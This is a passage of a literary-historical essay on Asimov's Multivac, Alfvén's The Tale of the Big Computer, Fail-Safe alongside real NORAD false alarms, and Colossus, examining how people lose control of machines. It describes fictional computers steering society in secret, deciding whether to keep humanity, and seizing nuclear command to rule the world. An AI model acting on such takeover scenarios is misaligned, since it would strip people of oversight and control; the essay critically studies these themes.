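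Whether Swift is in control depends on what counts as control. In "The Evitable Conflict", executives are free to disobey the Machines, but the Machines allow for this and disobeying changes nothing. Swift's refusals do change what the fleet does. If control means being able to override the machine, he has it and the executives do not. But he doesn't choose for any reason connected with the war, so he has kept the decision from Multivac without really making it himself.

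Citizens have no more control under Swift than under the Machines. The Machines of 2052 rule in secret, while officials in the war with Deneb hide the fact that Multivac isn't in charge. The public can't object to a bad decision because it doesn't know who made it. The crowds overhead think Multivac has just won the war, and within about a week it will be back at work on the problems of peace.

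## Alfvén's The Tale of the Big Computer (1966): a history of the handover

In Hannes Alfvén's book the computers take over in public, through one popular reform after another, whereas in Asimov's Multivac stories somebody usually hides something, such as the questions put to a voter or the coin that decided a war. Alfvén, a plasma physicist at the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm, won the Nobel Prize in 1970.

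Triple Canopy's *The Tale of the Big Computer*, an essay on the book's history, traces it to Alfvén's daughter Inger, a writer, who asked him for a fairy tale because her five-year-old son was tired of Winnie the Pooh. In his first draft, two male engineers and a woman with red lips discussed the future of society, and Inger told him to find another way to tell it. He rewrote it as a history written in the far future and finished it in a few summer months. He signed it Olof Johannesson, which kept it apart from his scientific work. One critic suggested that such a logical author must have come out of a computer laboratory, but within weeks everybody knew who he was.

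### The historian and the theorem

The narrator of Alfvén's *The Tale of the Big Computer* (1966) dates events from the first computer's first signals, so "B.C." stands for Before Computer. In the narrator's account, nature could not make computers directly from minerals, so it first produced living things and eventually human beings, who could help.

Triple Canopy's essay says that the narrator is a computer and that this is obvious by the end. The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Johannesson, Olof* allows that the narrator may be human, and the text supports either reading. The narrator compares living people to parasites, does not know what the most powerful computers are about to decide, and writes like someone who has toured the ruined cities. If the narrator is human, people have learned to see their own history entirely from the computers' point of view.

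The case for the handover rests on what the narrator calls the Sociological Complexity Theorem, which states that no human brain, or group of brains, can organise a society that keeps changing. Before computers, meteorologists could write down the equations for the weather three days ahead, but they needed more than three days to solve them. Governments were also too slow. By the time they had studied a problem and acted, new inventions had changed the conditions, and the measure often did harm. Adding people did not help, because speech and writing are slow and large organisations cooperate badly.

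Wiener warned in 1960 that people may understand a machine too slowly to stop it. Alfvén's narrator cites a theorem that people understand their own society too slowly, and concludes that they need the machine. The narrator calls the proof one of the finest achievements of the age but does not give it. Even if the theorem is true, it doesn't show that computers are fast enough, since they also speed up the changes to be analysed. Unlike the weather, people also react to forecasts, which can make the forecasts wrong.

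### Clerks, workers and managers

The handover begins with a fair test, in which a hundred selected accountants with calculating machines race one computer through the same long series of sums. The computer finishes before they are halfway, and a check shows that its answer is right. The accountants later get the wrong answer. Anyone who still doubts the computer can repeat part of the work, so people give up very little by trusting it with arithmetic.

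Computers next keep the books of banks and businesses, and then run whole factories. Workers retrain as maintenance men and clerks as programmers, so nobody is unemployed. The old friction between workers and office staff ends because neither group exists any more. The narrator mentions no vote or strike over these changes. The new jobs leave people some power, since the computers cannot run without maintenance men and programmers.

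The managing director gives up more. He used to guess how buying a new machine or closing a department would affect his profits. Now the computer calculates the result of each proposal and he picks the most profitable. He has to believe the figures because "the calculation was far too complex for him to check". Picking the highest profit takes no judgement, so he lets the computer do it when he is away on business. The computer also reads the catalogues and technical articles he has no time for, and eventually it makes the proposals too. Ascher had argued in 1962 that once somebody has settled the questions, the human decision is only an obvious last step. Alfvén's manager hands over that last step before he lets the computer settle the questions.

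He cannot rely on profit to judge the computer's decisions, even though a badly run firm loses money, because the computer keeps the accounts and nobody ever tries the proposals it rejected. He could take the decisions back, but once other firms' computers do the buying, a firm that returned to human salesmen would struggle to sell anything, because "only a computer could out-talk a computer". Each firm that automates makes it harder for the next one to refuse.

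### Teletotal, schools, courts and hospitals

Teletotal, a combination of telephone, radio and three-dimensional television, lets people work, shop and attend meetings from home. A computer combines their images into one boardroom, where a man can appear to be listening while he dozes in his armchair. People gain a great deal from it. They leave the noise and exhaust fumes of the big cities for villages and the countryside, and the empty streets become dumps for scrapped cars. Few people would want to refuse Teletotal, and doing so becomes almost impossible once the shops and offices have closed.

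A smaller version, minitotal, replaces the wristwatch. It starts as a convenience, with a switch for shutting out calls. It has to stay in contact with the nearest radio station for technical reasons, so the network can always locate its wearer, which the police find useful. The law then requires everybody to wear one, and an alarm sounds if anybody tries to take it off. The narrator calls it fortunate that nobody invented minitotal in the age of dictators.

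In education, teaching machines replace teachers. Since pupils can get any fact from the library computers at any time, there seems little point in remembering facts, and the state moves on to the "nullity school", where nothing is compulsory. Pupils may study whatever they like or renounce their right to learn anything at all. They could refuse this reform more easily than any other, by studying. The narrator is proud that the gap between those who know and those who don't has closed, because nobody needs to know anything.

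In the courts, a computer that cannot take sides weighs the evidence and prints a sentence within a second or so. Lawyers disappear, and with them the last limit on how complicated the law can be, since legislators no longer have to write laws that a lawyer can understand. Anyone convicted may appeal on the grounds that somebody wired or programmed the computer wrongly. The court then gives him all the wiring diagrams, the program and a punched tape of everything the computer did during the trial, and he needs to find only one indefensible error.

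The state has given the prisoner an unrestricted right to follow the working, but he can do almost nothing with it. The tapes are a mile long. Ordinary punched tape held ten characters to the inch, so a mile of it holds about 634,000. A prisoner who read one character a second for eight hours a day would need twenty-two days to read one tape, and he would have to know the code. The country has no lawyers and no compulsory schools, so probably nobody could help him.

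The police also use minitotal to run psychological tests, and they intern people who seem likely to commit a crime, much as Multivac's Corrections agents step in before a crime happens. Offences fall in every category, but the number of categories grows so fast that total crime increases. This is one of the few results in the book that counts against the computers, and the authorities respond by building bigger legal computers.

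"Health factories" replace hospitals. Sensors on every wrist detect illness early, which is a benefit. A conveyor belt then carries patients past computer-guided needles and scalpels while a loudspeaker plays soothing music. Some patients move to a second belt, which leads to a crematorium. The narrator is pleased that nobody dies of a doctor's carelessness any more, but doesn't compare death rates before and after the change, so a reader cannot tell whether the factories save lives. Doctors and teachers were too few to stop the "progressive elements" of society from getting rid of them.

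### A government that signs away its own job

Governments are by now about ten years behind events, because they need five years to notice a change and five more to act on it. Technicians propose a new computer to reorganise the administration. The ministers approve it, failing to see from the wiring diagram that it will replace them. The technicians "never had the chance" to explain in detail, which is the closest anyone comes to deception. When the ministers find out, they try to regain power, but none of them can program a computer. The state mounts the new machine in a gilt frame with a crown on top and lets the ministers sign their names once on every mile of tape, which is all that remains of delegation.

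Parliament then grows until every citizen is a member with an equal vote, a system the narrator calls the Complete Freedom Democracy. Citizens debate and vote by teletotal, but few can follow the bills, so the computer lists the one it judges best as Proposal No. 1. An attachment called the automatic voter votes yes to No. 1 and no to the rest. Anyone may switch it off without penalty, but people have little reason left to cast their own votes, because one person doing so changes nothing. Opponents would have to persuade half the country to switch theirs off and then agree on No. 2 or No. 3, which the computer also prepared.

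War ends along with governments. The narrator thinks governments stirred up most disputes and fought because they could not foresee the result. If the losing side had known it would lose, it would have preferred even a bad compromise. After some bad early mistakes, computers predict the outcome well enough for both sides to settle beforehand. No other reform in the book benefits people as much, and Alfvén, who was active in the disarmament movement, had reason to be sincere about it. In return, people give up their national governments for a worldwide computer network. Translation computers spare them from learning foreign languages.

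The last reform before the collapse is neurototal, a pea-sized unit that surgeons implant in a nerve to carry a person's thoughts to the network and signals back. It restores contact with the world for the blind and the deaf. Some people call it a violation of "personal integrity" and fear censorship of thought. The narrator dismisses this as nonsense because anyone can switch the unit off, and this time refusal seems to be a real choice. Many people still lack a unit when the collapse comes because, although the operation is simple, learning to use the unit takes a long time.

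Alfvén assumes throughout that nobody is deceived. Asimov's Machines conceal their steering, whereas Alfvén's computers publish their diagrams, and the automatic voter still has an off switch. People can't follow how the computers work because they no longer learn enough to do so. They can see for themselves that they are well fed and at peace. This is good evidence that the system works, but even many years of it would not show whether the whole system could fail at once.

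### The collapse and who gets the blame

One day teletotal breaks down. It recovers briefly and reports faults in the delivery system, then goes silent, and the lights and heating go off all over the world. People press their buttons and nothing happens. Within about two days they are hungry and thirsty. Power stations are ready to run but receive no signals. Engineers start a few by hand, and some factories with them, but these stop again for lack of raw materials and spare parts. Looters take axes from museums, though few know how to use them.

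In less than a year most of humanity is dead. People in the tropics, who can live on fruit, do better than people in cold countries, and anglers and gardeners do better than everyone else. The knowledge people need to survive is stored in the computers, which have no electricity.

Nobody in the narrator's time has proved what caused the disaster, because the evidence disappeared in the chaos. Two of the theories are technical. One is that a central computer sent a faulty signal that cut off its own power, so it could not send the correction, which would be a failure of feedback in Wiener's sense. The other is that the central computers, trying to deal with a local fault, called in extra machines and mistakenly took the ones that controlled the electricity supply.

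The other theories blame people. By this time the civil servants in charge of reorganisation had abolished the workers, clerks, intellectuals, managers and government. Only organisers, programmers and maintenance men were left, and the organisers had to keep abolishing jobs to justify their own. The narrator compares them to shipwrecked sailors running out of food, who all know that cannibalism is coming. Factions may have fought over the central computers by sending signals through the network, in a battle that could have lasted less than a second. A related theory relies on Parkinson's Law, the British writer C. Northcote Parkinson's joke that offices grow whether or not they have work to do. According to this theory, society must stop if a bureaucracy grows until everybody belongs to it.

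The narrator admits that there is no decisive proof of the bureaucratic theory but soon treats it as settled. By the end, the narrator blames the disaster on human lust for power and "moral shortcomings", without having presented any new evidence.

The right remedy depends on what the survivors blame for the collapse. If one faulty signal could black out the world, they should give each region its own power supply and teach people to run it, but if greedy officials were to blame, they should remove the officials. The survivors concentrate on removing people. Even the theory that a power struggle caused the collapse gives them little reason to do so, because the factions could do so much damage only by controlling everything from a few central computers. The narrator also reports the view that a society must have some fundamental defect if it can collapse like a house of cards whatever the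 trigger, but the rebuilders take little notice of it.

### Computers that no longer need people

The survivors live in small groups, learn one another's languages because the translation computers no longer work, and study old machines to work out how they operated. Eventually they restart a few computers. Proportionally, far more people have died than computers have broken, so there are now many computers for each person and too few people to maintain them.

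The survivors therefore build computers that find their own faults and order replacement parts. The historians discover that somebody had proposed this long before the disaster, but a clique of bureaucrats had blocked it because running the maintenance service gave them control of the computers and a position in society. The narrator treats this as sabotage that may have caused millions of deaths. It is also the only time in the history that anyone successfully refuses to make the computers more independent. The bureaucrats acted out of self-interest, but their obstruction kept the computers dependent on human beings.

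Real offices of the time depended on people in the same way. The dissertation *Kretslopp av data*, about the early use of computers in Sweden, finds that descriptions of "automatic" data processing played down the manual work it still required.

Next the survivors worry that the engineers who build computers might panic, seize power or go on strike. They link about a hundred advanced machines into a supercomputer that can produce other computers, including new supercomputers, using raw materials from computer-controlled mines. Vonnegut's rioters found that they could no longer put pressure on anyone by refusing to work, but Alfvén's survivors give up that power on purpose, as a safety measure.

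The narrator considers the computers that now rule morally superior to people, because human brains evolved as weapons and left people craving power, while computers began as problem-solvers and want only electricity and maintenance. Engineers have found circuits in the brain that seem to play a part in judgement and initiative, and they put copies into computers that write poetry and music. They leave these circuits out of computers that run important parts of society, because the circuits make a machine unreliable.

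At the end of the book, the supercomputers are calculating whether to keep human beings, and how many. The narrator expects them to keep some out of respect for tradition, as people kept some horses after engines arrived. In the United States, the number of horses and mules fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Human beings might also be useful as insurance, since they restarted the computers once before. But they might be a security risk, though a small one, because production would stop automatically if they revolted. The last consideration is whether "our society can afford mankind".

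None of these reasons involves a lust for power, so the computers' lack of it does not protect people. So far people's disempowerment has been relative, as in Vonnegut's Homestead, but a calculation of costs could now make it absolute and take away their food and shelter too. The narrator looks forward to the decision with complete confidence and closes with the words "We shall all live happily ever after."

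### Satire, warning or approval

The 1969 American paperback was titled *The End of Man?*. Its blurb, reproduced in Schlock Value's *The End of Man? by Olof Johannesson (Hannes Alfvén)* (2013), describes a "nightmare battle" between the last humans and the Big Computer, but the book contains no such battle.

Later readers disagree about how Alfvén meant the book. The Nobel Prize Museum's *Space Waves and a Tale*, a page about an exhibition on his work, calls it a satire. Ilshammar (2007), in *When Computers Became Dangerous*, calls it a dark satire whose moral is that people should not become enslaved to large and vulnerable computer systems. Triple Canopy's essay describes it as neither utopian nor dystopian, or both at once, and quotes a critic who compared its style to a corporation's annual report.

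Much of the praise is plainly ironic, since nobody could seriously recommend the second conveyor belt or a crime policy that produces more crime. But Alfvén's attack on politicians seems sincere. His narrator says that by the dawn of the computer age only gangsters, politicians and soldiers still killed people when threatened, and that they did it far more efficiently than Stone Age men with clubs. The computers look good partly because human government looks so bad. The book is best read as a warning by someone who saw some merit in rule by computers, since a reader who laughs at the health factories still has to say how else to prevent a nuclear war.

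The composer Karl-Birger Blomdahl read the book while recovering from a heart attack and persuaded Alfvén to help turn it into an opera. According to Triple Canopy's essay, the two men talked unsentimentally at a press conference in September 1967 about computers that would relieve people of chores and eventually of thinking. Blomdahl said he "would be pleased to be replaced by a supercomputer". He died in 1968, before he had begun composing the opera.

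In 2022, KTH staged a different opera based on the book, in its old reactor hall. The opera's makers say in KTH's *Nobel laureate Alfvén’s visionary portrayal of computers in the distant future* that they wanted to ask what it means to be human if people leave everything to computer systems.

### The Swedish computer debate

Swedish readers in 1966 could recognise the early chapters. In its description of a history of the country's mainframes, the publisher Arkiv lists computers that directed fighter aircraft, monitored the railways and the power grid, collected taxes and paid out benefits. Hardly anyone objected at first. Ilshammar shows that politicians in the early 1960s saw computers as neutral and useful, and saw no need for political control of them. He counted the proposals and questions about computers in the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, from 1960 to 1973 and found that they increased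 from 1968. Between 1969 and 1970, many members abruptly switched from promoting computers to questioning them.

The public argument broke out over the census of October 1970, although its questions differed little from those of 1960 and 1965. Critics objected that the authorities could link separate files through each citizen's personal number, and that Statistics Sweden, the government's statistics office, sold personal data. Some also warned that computer records look more reliable than they are, because they may be old, incomplete or badly sourced. This last complaint, about judging a computer's results, comes closest to Alfvén's concerns.

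The debate led to the Data Act of 1973, the first national law of its kind. Anyone who wanted to set up a computer register of personal data now needed permission, and a new Data Inspection Board supervised them. Because the act limited what computers could hold about people, it would have had some effect on minitotal, which tracks everybody's movements. The other reforms in the book hand decisions over to computers, which would have needed a different law. Ilshammar considers the book ahead of its time, because the debate began almost four years after it and was more about privacy than vulnerability.

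A historian of technology at KTH credits the book with more influence. In a 2024 proposal on Manifund, a funding website for charitable projects, he writes that the book stirred up debate among politicians and intellectuals until the privacy issue displaced it. Ilshammar's count gives this little support, at least for parliament, where activity picked up only in 1968. The historian was asking for $20,000 towards a new English edition, the first in more than half a century, so he had reason to stress the book's importance.

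He calls it the first work he knows of about a catastrophe in which superintelligent machines threaten humanity through a breakdown of government, and he points out that nobody in it has to exterminate people; they just stop being needed. This describes the last chapter well, but in the middle of the book most people die because the computers stop working. In November 2024 he reported that Stanford University Press had expressed interest in publishing the new edition.

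## Fail-Safe (1962): a defence system too fast and complex to verify

The disaster in *Fail-Safe* begins with a signal that nobody meant to send. Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, two American political scientists, developed the novel from a short story that Wheeler had published under a pen name in 1959. The *Saturday Evening Post* serialised it in October 1962, and the book came out on 22 October, the day President Kennedy told Americans that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba. According to *Time* magazine, it had sold 280,000 copies by the time Hollywood bought the rights for $500,000. Sidney Lumet's film, with Henry Fonda as the President, followed in 1964.

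A fail-safe device ends up in a safe state when it breaks. A fail-safe railway signal, for example, drops to "stop" when its wire snaps. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American nuclear bombers, applied the idea to aircraft. In an alert, bombers would fly towards fixed points outside Soviet territory and turn back there unless they received an order to attack, so a bomber with a broken radio would return home.

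### One condenser and six bombers

The story takes place in 1967. Screens at SAC's headquarters in Omaha show an unidentified aircraft near Greenland, and SAC sends its bombers to their fail-safe points as a precaution. The aircraft turns out to be an off-course airliner, and all the bombers turn round except one group of six.

A condenser, a small electrical component, blows in one of the machines at Omaha that transmit the order to attack. The fault lights a red lamp on a box in the cockpit of the group commander, Colonel Grady, and the box displays a code. Grady and his crew find that it matches the codes in the secret packets they carry. They cannot confirm the order by radio because the Soviet Union is jamming the frequencies, so they follow their instructions and head for Moscow.

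The officers in Omaha see on their screens that the group has passed its fail-safe point. The President sends fighters to shoot the bombers down, but the fighters run out of fuel and fall into the sea before they can catch up. He telephones Khrushchev, the jamming stops, and he personally orders Grady to turn back. Grady refuses. His standing orders require him to ignore any spoken recall once he has gone far enough, because the enemy could imitate a voice, even the President's. In the film his wife also pleads with him, and he wavers but flies on.

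American officers then help the Soviet air defences to attack their own bombers, but one gets through and destroys Moscow. To convince Khrushchev that the attack was an accident, and so prevent a general war, the President keeps a promise to have an American bomber destroy New York, where his wife is visiting.

### Knapp's argument and Raskob's question

When the alert begins, General Bogan is showing the Omaha war room to two visitors, Congressman Raskob and Gordon Knapp, whose company makes electronic equipment for the military. Knapp doubts the machines. He explains that an electronic system becomes more prone to accidents as it becomes more complex. He adds that the machines are so fast and intricate that their mistakes can be very subtle, and a person often cannot tell whether a machine is right.

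Arithmetic supports Knapp's claim about accidents. If each of the about 50,000 vacuum tubes in a SAGE computer had a one in a million chance of failing on a given day, a tube would fail about every twenty days, and a machine with ten times as many tubes would average one failure every other day. But most failures are obvious, because the machine stops or prints nonsense. His other claim, that people can't recognise a mistake, concerns the few failures that leave the machine running and produce a plausible answer. The blown condenser is one of these, since it sends a valid code.

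When Bogan assures Raskob that SAC has checks and counterchecks on everything, Raskob asks who checks the checker and who is responsible. Bogan says that the President is, while Knapp says that no one is. Raskob objects that the President can't possibly know everything that goes on in such a system, which would mean that he delegates to it without any check. The film returns to the question of responsibility when Moscow is about to be destroyed. The Soviet premier says that no human being did wrong, and the President replies that both of them are to blame for letting their machines get out of hand.

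In the film, Raskob also complains that once people have built machines to meet a situation, "they take over, they start creating situations". Frame Rated's *Fail Safe (1964)* connects this line with present-day worries about AI. Taken literally, the line fits the story badly, because SAC's equipment has no purpose of its own, unlike Multivac, which arranges its own destruction, or the computer in *Colossus* (1966), which pursues its own goal. No villain starts the war either. *Fail Safe (1964) and Dr. Strangelove (1964)*, an academic comparison of Lumet's film with Stanley Kubrick's satire, points out that a deranged base commander sends Kubrick's bombers to Russia, whereas a malfunction sends Lumet's. It adds that in both films the technological system leaves people little room to intervene.

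Raskob's line makes better sense as a remark about procedures. SAC sends up its bombers because of an airliner, which puts six of them where a false order can send them to Moscow. Without that precaution, the condenser's failure would have been harmless.

Knapp's argument also explains less of the disaster than it seems to. Bogan and his staff recognise the machine's mistake by comparing the group's course with the orders they know they gave, and they have time to bring in the President, the Pentagon and the Kremlin. They cannot override the mistake, however, because only the crew can turn the aircraft round. Grady could turn back at any moment, but he has no way to judge whether the order is genuine, and the crew have learned to distrust the radio link to the people who know it is false.

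### Why Grady does not turn back

The rule that stops Grady from listening makes sense, because if crews obeyed any voice that sounded like the President's, an enemy with a good mimic could call off a genuine retaliation. SAC must risk crews sometimes obeying a false recall or sometimes rejecting a true one, and it has chosen the second risk.

Grady is also being reasonable when he rejects the recall, given what he knows in the cockpit. Suppose he believes one attack order in a hundred is a mistake, and that in a real war there is an even chance of the Soviets broadcasting a false recall. Out of a hundred orders, he would expect one true recall and about fifty false ones. When he hears the President's voice, the odds are still about fifty to one that it is a trick. His wife's voice should be stronger evidence, because the Soviets would find it harder to imitate at short notice, which may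 be why he wavers.

These odds depend mostly on how rare he thinks mistakes are. The more firmly the Air Force assures its crews that the system cannot send a false order, the more certainly they will treat any attempt to correct one as enemy deception, which helps to make the error irreversible. A secret recall code, as well protected as the attack code, would have solved most of the problem, but the President can only try to persuade the crews by voice.

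The same suspicion spreads to people with much better information than Grady. Bogan's deputy, Colonel Cascio, decides that the whole emergency is a Soviet trick and tries to seize command of the war room. In the film, Bogan tells the Soviet commander which of the last bombers is an unarmed decoy. The commander doesn't believe him and sends fighters after it.

Groeteschele, a professor who advises the Pentagon, has the opposite fault of trusting his own reasoning too much. According to TCM's *Fail Safe*, he recommends following up the accident with the full power of the United States. He expects the Soviet leaders to calculate that retaliation is pointless and surrender. Time's reviewer complained in *Potshots at the Pentagon* that Burdick was attacking the Pentagon's scientific advisers as wildly as he had once attacked American diplomats. But nobody can test Groeteschele's advice beforehand,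 which is the weakness Wiener saw in war games.

### Hook, the Air Force and the order to attack

In their introduction, Burdick and Wheeler called the book "unfortunately, a 'true' story", and added that although the accident might not happen in the way they described, the laws of probability guaranteed that it would happen eventually.

*Fail-Safe*'s argument that an accidental attack is certain is a bad one as it stands. If the chance of an attack were 1 per cent every year, the total chance would pass 50 per cent after 69 years and 95 per cent after about 300. But the yearly chance can fall as engineers repair the faults they discover. If it began at 1 per cent and halved every ten years, the total would never rise above about 18 per cent. The argument supports calling an accident possible, and perhaps likely, but calling it certain would require showing that the risk never falls towards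 zero.

Time listed technical errors in the novel. Bombers in an alert would fly singly to separate points and arrive at different times. Strategic Air Command (SAC) had no fail-safe machines at Omaha and no black boxes in its cockpits. Above all, each pilot had to turn round at his point unless he received a positive spoken order to proceed, so a breakdown in communications would send the bombers home. Only the President could give that order, which went out as a complex series of coded messages that people at several levels of command had to authenticate. The magazine concluded that the novel's premise completely reversed the real fail-safe principle.

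The last charge is unfair. Grady's group attacks because it has received a false positive order with the right code, not because its radio has gone dead. The Air Force's rule fully protects against a failed link, but much less well against a fault that imitates a message. Authentication is the stronger reply to Burdick and Wheeler. If the real order passed through several people who each had to check it, no single component could issue it. The accident in the novel requires a machine that holds a valid code and can transmit it without anybody's agreement, and SAC denied having one.

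Sidney Hook, a philosopher at New York University, reviewed the novel in the *New Leader* and expanded the review into a short book, *The Fail-Safe Fallacy* (1963). In a passage that *Time* quotes, he called the novel "intellectually scandalous" and "morally objectionable". He argued that it exaggerated the risks of defending freedom until readers lost sight of what he considered a much greater and more immediate danger to a free world. His objection was partly that a frightened public might give up weapons he thought it needed.

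The critic Robert Brustein mocked Hook for wasting "some eighty-odd pages" of technical argument on a shoddy fantasy. Hook answered in The New York Review of Books that the text ran to fewer than 27 small pages. Brustein apologised for the figure but kept his opinion, calling Hook's remarks on the novel "weirdly inappropriate". He had a point, since fiction need not be technically accurate, but Burdick and Wheeler gave up that defence when they told readers that the story was true.

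Brians, in *Nuclear Holocausts*, a study of atomic war in fiction, accepts that critics can answer the detailed complaints about equipment and procedure, and thinks that such novels work mainly as metaphor. He considers any particular accident extremely unlikely, but is horrified that one is possible at all. He finds the mishaps that start the attack more persuasive than the story's resolution.

The film ends with a notice from its producers, which Murphy (2025) reproduces in *Fail Safe (1964)*. It gives the "stated position" of the Defense Department and the Air Force that, because of their safeguards, such events "cannot happen". Few viewers in 1964 could check this, because the procedures were secret. People can now examine real failures of the warning system, although these involved false reports of a Soviet attack, not a false order to launch an American one.

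### The moon over Greenland, 1960

The first of these alarms came two years before the novel. The United States had built a radar station at Thule in Greenland to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. The station reported to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command responsible for warning of an attack. On 5 October 1960, days after the station began operating, the system raised its alarm to level five, the highest level. According to *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015), the reports gave a 99.9 per cent certainty that a massive attack was under way.

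The radar had detected the rising moon. *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the Air Defense Command's official history of the radar network, explains that NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because it was not followed by predictions of where the missiles would land. The radar swept two fan-shaped beams, one above the other, and the moon took twenty minutes to climb from the lower to the upper. A missile could cover most of the distance from the Soviet Union in that time. Wright notes that some accounts describe the staff calmly checking the system, while others describe something close to panic.

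Engineers soon stopped echoes from the moon from reaching the computer. The same history then lists false alarms from vehicles driving near the radar reflectors, from test equipment, and from satellites and their fragments, each of which needed its own fix. These repairs are evidence against a fixed yearly risk. They also show that the designers could not list the causes of error in advance, and the figure of 99.9 per cent did not account for causes nobody had thought of.

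### The simulated attack, 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, at SAC and in the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet missile attack. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the aircraft from which the President would command a nuclear war took off without him. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, shows that NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data passed into the live display. Newspapers had wrongly reported that somebody loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce exactly how the simulated data had reached the display.

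This false alarm was harder to recognise than the one caused by the moon, because programmers had designed the data to look like a real attack. The picture on the screens was consistent, so studying it more closely would not have helped, and the staff needed evidence from other sources. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes two, radars that could detect approaching warheads and satellites that could detect launches almost anywhere on Earth, and neither showed an attack.

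Accounts differ on how quickly people recognised the false alarm. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports some scepticism from the start, because relations with Moscow were fairly calm at the time. But a later summary by the National Security Archive reports that eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD, whose job was to catch such errors, concluded that an attack was under way.

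Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, tells a related story in his memoirs. A military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the President when he learned in a third call that the other warning systems had detected nothing. The archive dated this episode to November 1979, but the time of night better matches the alarm of June 1980.

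### The 46-cent chip, 1980

The incident most like the condenser failure in Burdick and Wheeler's novel occurred in June 1980. NORAD continually sent a test message to the other command posts to check that its lines to them were working. The message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June a 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled these messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

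At about 2.26 a.m. SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. SAC's duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft and had them start their engines. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, gives three reasons why all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were false. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. At one point the Pentagon's display showed that 220 missiles had already landed, which the officers reading it could easily disprove.

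The command posts caught the error by judging the result, but working out how the machine had produced it took much longer. NORAD had no display of its own outgoing messages, so it could not see what it was sending to the other command posts. Its engineers ran the system in the same configuration to reproduce the fault, and on 6 June it happened again. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, told Carter the next day that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail under test. Knapp was therefore right that people can't keep up with the machine's workings, but wrong to conclude that they can't tell whether its results are correct, at least while they had satellites and radars that did not depend on the faulty equipment.

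### People as the safeguard

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war. People in the system had recognised that its electronics had failed, and starting a bomber's engines does not launch it on an attack. "We are not controlled by them", they wrote of the computers. Brown likewise told Carter that there would be more false alerts, but that "human safeguards" would prevent anything irretrievable.

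The record largely supports this, and it supports the main point made by Hook and the Air Force. None of these alarms led to an order to attack, and no missile attack conference, the emergency call that would have brought in the President, had ever taken place. Unlike Multivac's officials, the staff were also used to doubting their equipment. Between January 1979 and June 1980 they held 3,703 routine conferences about signals that posed no threat, or nearly seven a day.

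Burdick and Wheeler have a good case too. A part worth less than half a dollar did produce a convincing official message, through a feature the designers had added to make the system more reliable. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, judged in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the failures of 1979 and 1980 had been preventable, and that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had already written to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

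The human safeguard was also slower than the senators' praise suggests. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the incidents minute by minute and concludes that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". On 3 June the alert lasted 33 minutes, although NORAD had told SAC almost at once that it saw no missiles. The Pentagon's duty officer escalated to a more serious conference after everybody had decided the data were wrong. According to Hart and Goldwater, he did this to end the incident formally, but the procedure required a flying command post to get ready, and one took off over the Pacific after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat. Three days later SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again, although NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, and kept them on alert for 13 minutes after the conference ended. The paper suggests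 the checklists would have worked better with an entry for not trusting the display.

The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, adds that the outcome depended on lucky timing. If the false data had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a crisis in relations, the officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse. During a real test, the satellites would have detected missiles and so would not have contradicted the display. Such a test was plausible, because in March 1980 the Soviet Union had fired four submarine missiles in an exercise and one had seemed to be heading for the United States.

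Hart and Goldwater had the opposite worry, that officers busy with false data might fail to recognise a real attack that followed it. SAC's crews in the novel reject a true recall for a similar reason, because they have been prepared for deception. Without better evidence, a warning system can reduce one of these errors only by accepting more of the other. In 1980 the Air Force chose to make better use of the evidence it had. SAC's duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack. Under most conditions, he now had to compare NORAD's figures with the data coming directly from the satellites and radars first.

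## Colossus (1966) and The Forbin Project (1970): a defence computer built without an off switch

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the American President hands command of the country's nuclear missiles to a computer inside a mountain, where nobody can reach it or switch it off. The computer soon uses the missiles to rule the world. Jones had been a Royal Navy commander, and this was his first novel. Universal released a film of it in 1970, directed by Joseph Sargent.

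### The novel and the film

Both versions follow Charles Forbin, the scientist who designed Colossus, and most of the plot is the same.

| | Novel | Film |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | The 1990s, in a United States of North America | The United States in the near future |
| First exchange of missiles | The computers destroy both missiles in flight, and the explosions kill thousands | Colossus stops the Soviet missile, but the American one destroys a Siberian oil field and a nearby town |
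| Punishment for sabotage | A warhead explodes in its silo and a Soviet missile hits Los Angeles | Warheads explode in silos in both countries |
| Site of the next computer | The Isle of Wight | Crete, with 500,000 inhabitants |
| Forbin's last word | "Never!", followed by a doubtful "Never?" | "Never!" |

Forbin's attitude at the start also differs. In the novel he tells the President that he doubts whether any machine should have absolute military power, though only after he has built Colossus. The President, glad to be rid of the burden, ignores him. In the film both men seem delighted with their achievement and have not thought through the consequences, as Jovial Jay complains in *Colossus*.

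### Calm, fast and out of reach

In the film, the President explains his decision in a televised speech, which Sci-fi interfaces' *Overview* (2019) transcribes. He says that Colossus studies intelligence reports and decides from the facts alone whether an attack is coming. According to him, it can take in more knowledge than the greatest genius who ever lived, feels no fear, hate or envy, and cannot act "in a sudden fit of temper".

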